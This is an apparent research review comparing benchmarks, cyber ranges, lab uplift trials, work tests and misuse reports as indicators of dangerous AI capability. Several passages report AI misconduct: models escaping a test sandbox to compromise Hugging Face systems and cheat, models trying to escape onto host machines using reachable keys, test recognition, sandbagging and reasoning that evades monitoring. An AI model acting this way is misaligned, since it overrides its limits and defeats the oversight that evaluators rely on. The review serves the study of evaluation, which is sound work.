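# Real-world signs of dangerous AI capability: job tests, usage data, revenue and misuse reports compared with benchmarks

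## What an indicator of dangerous capability has to do

An indicator of dangerous AI capability is any measurement used to judge whether an AI system could help cause serious harm. The usual indicator is a test score. A developer runs a new model on a fixed set of tasks, compares its score with a threshold, and uses the result to help decide whether to release the model and how tightly to restrict it. After release, other evidence accumulates. Professionals grade the model's work against their own, companies log what customers do with it, revenue rises or falls, defenders record the software flaws it finds, and investigators publish cases of misuse. Test scores have a patchy record, so it matters whether this later evidence tracks dangerous capability better. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation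 gap", meaning that test results from before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system is in practice.

All of these signals are indirect, because nobody can directly measure a model's skill at breaking into networks, just as psychologists can't directly measure a person's conscientiousness. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) uses psychology's term and calls a capability a construct, meaning something researchers can only infer from indicators. Kearns points out that policymakers care about a mathematics benchmark only because they want to know whether the system can do mathematics. The same is true of hacking and biology, except that almost nobody wants to see those capabilities demonstrated in full.

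### The basic terms

A threat-relevant skill is one that would materially help someone, or the AI system itself, cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets a demanding standard for hacking. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can, with no human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. In biology, an example would be talking a beginner through viral reverse genetics, the laboratory procedure for producing a live virus from genetic material.

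Whether a model materially helps an actor cause harm depends on what resources the actor already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder up to it. A model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges, so it brings a novice little closer to a bomb. The same explanations might help a state that already has trained scientists and a civilian nuclear industry. A capability score is therefore an incomplete measure of danger unless it is tied to a particular actor.

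A static benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run on a model outside real use. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the patch for each flaw and has 300 turns to build an attack. A program checks how far it gets along 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Of eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 reached the last step, on one flaw and with its vendor's own tools. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public, reached it on 18. In biology, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test consists of questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting with human pathogens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that, according to the test's maker, SecureBio, a score of just 31% beats the median expert, even though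 the experts answered questions from their own specialties.

Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, time and money that testers use to get a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* varied the number of tokens (word fragments) a model may use on a task before the test stops. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could usually finish hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, the same model could usually finish tasks that take about four hours. If a score is still rising when the model reaches the token limit, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. In biology, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which means that the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

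That experiment measured uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Zhang's novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone, on tasks they could do at a computer. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial with 153 novices in which AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a set of procedures that together model viral reverse genetics. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave AI tools to half of 157 participants and found mostly insignificant effects on whether they could complete a whole attack.

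Half of the participants who had AI in that hacking trial ran into refusals. Refusals are one kind of safeguard, along with misuse filters, account bans and access limits. Safeguards stop people from using a deployed model's skills for harm. They can change quickly while the model's skill stays the same, or strengthen as its skill grows. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests on one set of tests in which people try to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

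### The path from skill to public signal

A skill inside a model becomes public knowledge by a long route. Take a criminal who wants to break into a company's network:

1. The model has the skill.
2. The criminal gets access to the model.
3. The safeguards allow the use, or the criminal finds a way round them.
4. The criminal actually tries.
5. The attempt works.
6. Someone notices, and recognizes the part that AI played.
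7. Someone publishes the case.

A static benchmark gives evidence about whether the model has the skill, but not about any of the later steps that lead to misuse. A report of successful misuse covers the last step, and exists only if all the earlier ones happened.

A hypothetical example shows how the number of publicly reported cases can fail to track a model's capability. Suppose 100 people with access to a model try to use it for intrusion. Safeguards stop half of them, and a fifth of the rest succeed, which makes ten break-ins. Investigators spot the role of AI in three, and one becomes public. If a new model doubles the success rate while stricter safeguards halve the number of people who get through, the public count is still one, though the model is twice as good at the job. If instead the model's skill stays the same and investigators become twice as good at spotting AI, the public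 count doubles, and a newspaper could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the models had improved.

A model may have a dangerous capability before any customer uses it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking skill in Astra, which it had not yet released, so invoices, usage logs and misuse reports could not have shown anything. A model can also cause harm without an outside user asking it to or a criminal gaining access. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models in an internal hacking test found a way out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, users can strip out the developer's safeguards more easily and the developer cannot monitor them, so outsiders have to notice misuse.

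Revenue and usage data are indirect evidence of dangerous capability. They show which ordinary tasks customers use a model for once they have access, and what they find worth paying for. How much we can infer from this about threat-relevant skill depends on how far the legitimate and harmful work draw on the same ability. Writing software for a bank requires many of the same skills as writing tools for an intrusion. Drafting emails has almost nothing in common with growing a virus, so even high revenue from email drafting would not be evidence of a model's skill with pathogens.

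### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry (2024) give the clearest earlier statement of this ladder in *The PPOu Framework*, which assesses how likely people are to put a given AI system, X, to a given malicious use, Y. They split the problem into three stages: whether X can do Y at all, how well it does Y, and whether people use it for Y in practice. They acknowledge that the framework can't address dangers nobody has thought of, because someone has to specify Y first.

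Testers can establish plausibility with a single success, or something close to one. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try whatever they can think of. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin, so that testers count a use as plausible if a system falls short but extra training or better tools might get it there. A negative result is much harder to trust because a better prompt might have worked, which they call the capability elicitation problem.

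Performance covers quality, reliability, cost and ease of use, and above all whether X beats what an attacker already has. Benchmarks, experiments and cost models belong at this stage. Goldstein and Sastry's example is a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise alarmed policymakers, but nobody had checked whether a search engine would have served the students as well, so it was evidence of plausibility but provided very little evidence about performance.

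Investigators studying observed use look at how AI was applied, who used it and how often. They draw on AI companies' monitoring of their own services, journalism, open-source investigations and incident databases. Observation can correct experts' expectations. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that public encryption code would let the Soviets into American networks, but instead criminals used encryption to hide. However, much misuse goes undetected, and the undetected cases may differ systematically from the detected ones, since clumsy users are presumably easier to catch.

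Goldstein and Sastry built their framework to estimate the likelihood of misuse, so using it to infer capability from misuse reverses its purpose. A well-documented attack in which the AI did the hard part is good evidence that the AI has the skill. An absence of reported attacks is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because the cause could be weak models, strict safeguards, criminals who haven't tried, or investigators who missed the attacks. A single "observed use" stage doesn't separate these explanations, so an indicator has to spell out the steps between capability and observed use. The framework also deals mainly with people who use AI systems, and the Hugging Face break-in involved no such person.

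### Four tests for any indicator

A trustworthy indicator should change when threat-relevant skill grows, and because of that growth. Accurate counting does not guarantee this. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses self-driving cars in California, where companies reported how often their test vehicles dropped out of automated mode. The figures are useful records of testing, but they are not a safety ranking because each company chose its own routes and conditions. Benchmarks have the same problem because a long chain of proxies separates their scores from the harm people care about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and warns that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the actual harm.

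Lag is the time between a model gaining a skill and an indicator showing it. The hacking trial by Aguirre and colleagues ran from September 2025 to January 2026, used models from 2025, and came out on May 28, 2026. Much the same team gave the same challenges to agents built on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that took no real hacking knowledge. The two results do not contradict each other, because the trial tested people using chatbots and the second study tested agents doing the work themselves. But anyone who relied on the trial in June 2026, just after it came out, would have badly misjudged what a novice could do.

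An indicator is noisy when it moves for reasons other than a change in capability. A system with more users will produce more incidents even if it is no more capable, so a raw incident count partly measures popularity. Counting different kinds of incident together adds more noise. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI usage, and acknowledges that the incident index combines harms that happened, misuse that companies blocked, and lawsuits over alleged harm. The paper expresses confidence that usage is growing much faster than incidents. But this finding rests on three annual data points and a mixed index, so it is weak evidence of what the models can do.

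The last test is whether an indicator resists gaming. Gaming means moving the indicator, on purpose or through training pressure, without changing what it is meant to measure. The standard warning is Goodhart's law: once people treat a measure as a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose a company advertises its score on 41 known browser flaws, then trains its next model on write-ups of those flaws. The score could climb towards 41 without the model doing any better on a flaw it hasn't seen. Developers can also game an indicator by reporting results selectively, and Kearns cites evidence that this has distorted Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. If a developer enters ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will overstate the model's quality by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations of the error, assuming the errors follow a bell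 curve.

Developers can also have a reason to want low scores on tests of dangerous skills, because a high score may delay a release. Goldstein and Sastry note that companies under pressure to get to market have a reason not to test too thoroughly. Models can also game a test without a person planning it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did it to get test solutions and cheat on the evaluation. The break-in was much better evidence of hacking skill than the score they were cheating to get.

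### Early warning and confirmation

How much each test matters depends on what the indicator is for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan for "early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold meant to be crossed before a model reaches a dangerous level. For early warning, a short lag is essential and some false alarms are acceptable. OpenAI took this approach with Astra when it tightened security and paused some internal work on a finding of "cannot rule out", though that finding would be weak evidence that the model had the skill.

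An indicator used to confirm a capability has the opposite requirements from one used to warn of it. To show that a skill is real and matters outside the laboratory, the indicator needs a strong link to that skill and little noise, but it can be slow. A carefully investigated attack is good confirmation but nearly useless as a warning, because there is already a victim. Policymakers face a version of this trade-off that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. No single indicator resolves this trade-off, so the practical choice is usually which ones to combine.

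## Benchmarks, attack simulations and controlled trials

Evidence from customers, defenders and investigators is worth collecting only if it adds something to the tests that developers and governments already run. Those tests vary widely in quality. Some are little more than exams with an answer key. Stronger ones include a simulated company network that security professionals tried to make hard to break, and a laboratory study in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks trying to grow cells and make a virus.

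### How a fixed test produces a score

Hacking benchmarks mostly take one of two forms. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides a string of text on a vulnerable system and the model passes by finding it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) traces this format to human competitions. Exploit benchmarks, such as ExploitBench, use real flaws that the software's makers have already fixed. A program grades both kinds of test, so scoring takes little effort and is hard to dispute. But the tests are easier than real hacking because each contains a flaw that someone has already planted or found, while a real attacker may spend weeks on a system with no way in.

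Testers can't safely do the equivalent with dangerous pathogens, so most biology tests are written tests, such as the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Random guessing earns 25% on four-option questions, so a raw score means very little until human experts have taken the same test. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, two widely used tests, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cover factual knowledge and short tasks on a computer but no hands-on lab work.

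### Many benchmarks on one scale

Any single benchmark is informative only over a narrow band of ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gets round this by stitching many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a single capability number, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. They then assume that

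score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit better than that scores 73%, one three units better scores 95%, and one four units better scores 98%. So the first unit of progress adds 23 points to the score and the fourth adds only 3, although capability improves equally each time.

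A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. Its units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the public scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

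Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models not trained to reason this way improved by 6 points a year. The index shows a year of progress much more reliably than it ranks rival models. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7 is well within that interval.

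Merging benchmarks seems to remove noise. Ho and colleagues checked their merged capability scores against a separate measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can finish at a given success rate. The merged scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

A single capability score can hide large differences in dangerous skills. Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that one number can describe a model's capability, though they concede it cannot capture everything a model can do. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are only half a point apart on Epoch's index. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model, reports scores of 12.5% for Opus 5 and 55.9% for Sol on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Differences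 in refusals or test settings could explain some of that gap. Even so, a government that watched only the index would have treated the two models as equally good at hacking.

### Full marks and fresh flaws

Earlier in 2026, no publicly available model could carry out more than one ExploitBench attack from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra then scored 100%, up from 78.5% for Sol, so the benchmark can no longer measure further improvement.

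OpenAI also worried that these old flaws had appeared in the models' training data, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws in the same browser engine, all from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0%. Leaked answers may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI says some may not permit a full attack. Sol's score fell much further, to 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on the length of a run.

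Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the old flaws and at least 3.4 times Sol's on the new ones. The old test was saturated, so it hid most of the gap between the models. During the newer test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which a score based on known flaws could not capture.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, covers FrontierCyber, a harder set of tasks on real software and hardware. Astra also improved sharply on these tasks but still failed many of them.

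| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, older flaws | 78.5% | 100% | OpenAI |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 flaws | 5.5% (11.5% with looser limits) | 39.0% | OpenAI |
| ExploitGym, known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% | OpenAI |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% | OpenAI |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | Irregular |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | Irregular |
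| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | Irregular |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | Irregular |

Both models did better on Irregular's Hard challenges than on its Medium ones, so the designers' difficulty ratings evidently don't quite match what is hard for a model. The Elite row has the opposite problem to ExploitBench, because both scores are zero and don't show whether Astra is close to solving any of those challenges.

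People in the industry expected this. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, from July 2026, David Slater of the security company Armadin said that its AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with some extra training and human expertise. By the end of 2025, Armadin had dismissed the public benchmarks as "totally saturated." Slater sells AI hacking services and has an interest in that conclusion, but Astra's results support it. He wanted tests with longer attacks in realistic environments and a record of what each attack costs.

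### Leaked questions and bad answer keys

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark, had different flaws. Models must fix real bugs in open-source software, and hidden tests check each fix. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI abandoned it in February. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the hidden tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first flaw raises scores and the second lowers them, so readers can't safely correct for both by adjusting scores in one direction.

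When Ho and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified alone to predict how long a task a model could handle, their predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. Claude models also scored higher on the benchmark than their general capability implied, which Ho and colleagues read as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on coding. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company chose to train for.

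### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The clearest measurement of how much a test's setup matters comes from outside security. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features.

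The difference lies in memory. With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down between moves. OpenAI's features also preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress the history when it no longer fits. The run with these features also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. When ARC Prize turned the model's reasoning effort down to "low", Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with OpenAI's features.

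OpenAI had found the same thing with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard gets past the first level. Sol solved all six once OpenAI turned on the two settings.

ARC Prize now publishes both numbers. The standard harness score compares companies' models on equal terms, while the other measures how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. The higher number matters more for dangerous skills, because an attacker has no reason to handicap the model for a fair comparison, and these features come with OpenAI's ordinary programming interface. A safety tester who ran a hacking benchmark with the equivalent of the plain harness at low effort could easily underestimate the model badly.

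There is reason for some caution about vendors' own figures too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after Astra's launch.

### Models that know it's a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

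A model's ability to recognize a test matters most when the test measures behavior. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and checks whether it attacks anything outside its permitted target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Astra's result could mean that it respects limits, but a model that recognized such tests and behaved differently elsewhere would get the same score.

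The worry with tests of skill is that a model will deliberately underperform, which is often called sandbagging. A model that fails on purpose can look the same as one that lacks the skill. Evaluators can partly check for this by reading the model's written reasoning for signs of holding back. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring, though Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. This is somewhat reassuring because building a browser attack is very complex.

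Sandbagging, in which a model fails a test on purpose, is another reason to trust a low score less than a high one. A model can't fake a working attack on a flaw it has never seen. A high score can still mislead if the model got it by breaking the test itself. Slater told Axios that models were trying to escape onto the cloud machines that hosted Armadin's tests, using whatever keys they could reach.

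### Capability is not yet risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in 2025 that even a benchmark with none of these faults would tell us little about danger. A standard risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. Choosing a skill to test identifies the hazard. Measuring the skill helps estimate frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works reliably, but it doesn't cover the other factors that affect frequency or show how bad the consequences would be.

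They say that for attackers to take up a new AI tool, it has to cut costs, let them attack more victims at once, be usable without much expertise, or help them get past defenses. How much harm it then does depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint center saw no notable increase in 2023, even though studies showed that language models write good scam emails and ChatGPT had been out since November 2022. A separate industry count rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group behind it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. If losing free web addresses hurts scammers that much, writing the emails was probably never the hard part. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some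 scammers deliberately make their emails obviously suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, researchers who tested how fluent the emails were measured the wrong skill.

Their logic about what a benchmark leaves out still seems right, but their estimate of the danger is out of date. They judged the risk to be moderate based on a case study of chat assistants, in which attackers asked a model technical questions and got moderately accurate answers. By 2026, agents such as those that Sperisen and colleagues tested were doing the hacking themselves. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could reliably finish had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling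 time of eight months.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI has tried to make its tests more like real attacks by using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing or testing break-ins. A model must get from an initial foothold to control of the network without anyone dividing the task into steps for it. An early range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

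That network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately built in a chain of flaws for the model to find. Its successor, Zero Energy, has no such chain. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. It models a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate domains for corporate staff, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and automated endpoint protection monitors the machines.

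The model starts on an outside computer with network access and no login for any of the domains. AISI gives it no guidance beyond its goal, which is to recover the stored password hash of the research domain's chief administrator account. The hash would give the model control of the Windows systems in that domain. This task is very close to one of the two ways a model can reach OpenAI's Critical rating, and few tests measure a feared capability so directly.

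AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all 12 less than one time in 20.

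The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on any earlier range. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The five hours in that headline are not typical, since the median run took about three times as long.

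AISI is frank about the limits:

- It had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result concerns skill and not what a customer could get the public version to do.
- Nobody was defending the network. Endpoint software ran automatically, but no human or AI responded to alarms.
- One important Windows protection, which isolates stored credentials, was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation.
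- The software updates dated from before September 2026.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The router mistake can't explain the result by itself, because Sol failed on the same range. The absence of defenders is a legitimate concern, because fifteen hours of experiments on a company's login servers would give defenders a lot of time to detect the attack.

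Other limits, by contrast, could make the test understate the danger. Zero Energy had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old machines that real companies accumulate, both of which usually help an attacker. AISI also did not test the model with a skilled human operator or a bigger budget.

The range results change the assessment of three of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's four conditions. The attack is cheap at $168 a run, an attacker could launch many at once, and the person giving the order needs almost no expertise. AISI didn't test the fourth condition, getting past live defenders. Even without that test, the National Cyber Security Centre has advised that organizations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

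### Novices in a real laboratory

The best-designed test in biology, the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, produced a much less dramatic result. It ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The investigators recruited people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models plus the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Everyone got four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment.

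Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no protocols and no help from staff. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the middle three. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

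Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit from AI: 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

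The models may still have helped. The investigators had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The models of that summer most likely gave a modest benefit, and a very large one is improbable.

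Leading models were already outscoring experts on benchmarks of protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. The investigators chose these models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and on a benchmark of DNA-assembly problems. Yet participants struggled to get useful help with DNA assembly. The models frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group requested the correct materials about as often as the group without AI.

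One reason is that the benchmark questions come from experts and use technical language. Beginners, unlike virologists, often don't know what to ask and can't spot a bad answer. Some of the skill is also physical, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Poor use of the models may have mattered too, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture, so telling novices to ask more questions probably wouldn't have improved the result.

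The trial may also understate the obstacles. The investigators supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants practiced the steps separately. Someone working in secret would have to obtain both and combine the steps into one project alone.

The trial's greatest weakness as a guide to late 2026 is its age. On Epoch AI's index, o3, one of the strongest models available when the trial began, scores 147. By February 2026, when the results came out, GPT-5.3 Codex had reached 156, and by June Claude Fable 5 was above 162. AISI's range result came much faster, but it still appeared after GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale. The warning before the launch was OpenAI's August statement about Critical hacking skill, which rested on preliminary evaluations. Fixed tests can badly overstate how much a model will help a beginner at a laboratory bench, and they cannot measure further progress once the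 best models get everything right. They are still among the few kinds of evidence that a developer can have before deciding whether to release a model.

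## Work tasks graded by professionals

The novices in the laboratory trial had help from models that outscored experts on written tests, yet they gained much less than those scores would suggest. One response is to test models on work that people do for a living instead of exam questions, and have professionals such as accountants or animators judge whether the work is good enough. These tests are still static benchmarks.

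The two tests of this kind that get most of the attention give very different results for the same model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model's work was at least as good as a professional's in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, a test that OpenAI built. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 6.3% for the same model on the Remote Labor Index. A claim that a model can do real jobs is therefore useful evidence about danger only if it specifies which jobs.

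### How GDPval works

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue in *GDPval* that adoption rates and economic growth are lagging indicators of what AI can do, because inventions such as electricity took years or decades to spread through the economy. Testing models directly on paid work should give earlier evidence.

GDPval covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and are the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. GPT-4o labeled every task that the US Labor Department lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks could be done on a computer, with important and frequent tasks given more weight.

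Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished version done by a human. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a client quote from a price list, following World Health Organization standards that the model must look up. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. At least three people reviewed each task.

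The published scores come from a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and ranks unlabeled pieces of work, and each comparison takes over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so a model's score is based on 1,980 judgments. The main figure is the share of judgments in which the grader rated the model's work as good as or better than the professional's.

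Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in 2025, at 47.6%. It did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. A win can therefore reflect better thinking or better-looking slides, and the overall score doesn't separate them. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and view its files as images. This removed the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. The prompt raised the model's win rate by five percentage points, though it presumably added nothing to the model's knowledge of law or accounting.

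Human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Averaging many judgments cancels out random disagreement, but it can't remove a preference that graders share, such as a liking for neat slides. An automated grader agreed with the humans 66% of the time, which is close to the human figure, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

GDPval leaves out manual labor and tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. The model gets the full context in its instructions and has one chance to finish, with no feedback. Performance fell when the designers supplied less context. GDPval still had the best coverage of the tests compared in *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, at 47.8% of all work activities and 58.5% of skills.

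### From 47.6% to 84.9%

GDPval scores rose quickly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, which should be the stronger version of GPT-5.5, scored only 82.3%, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better. *The GDPval leaderboard*, published by Mercor, which makes a rival work benchmark, gives a top score of 79.9% on the 220 public tasks.

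OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra. It reported other work tests instead, including Agents' Last Exam (59.3%) and AutomationBench (41.4%). OpenAI may simply have omitted GDPval because it left little room for higher scores. Brand and Burnham had already called it the closest to saturation of the three work benchmarks they reviewed, and noted that on some tasks there may be no way to improve on the human's work. Patwardhan and colleagues had anticipated this problem and said the test could continue indefinitely if stronger models' work replaced the human baseline. Readers of the announcement can't place Astra on the GDPval trend, though it is the model whose hacking skill they would most want to compare with its office work.

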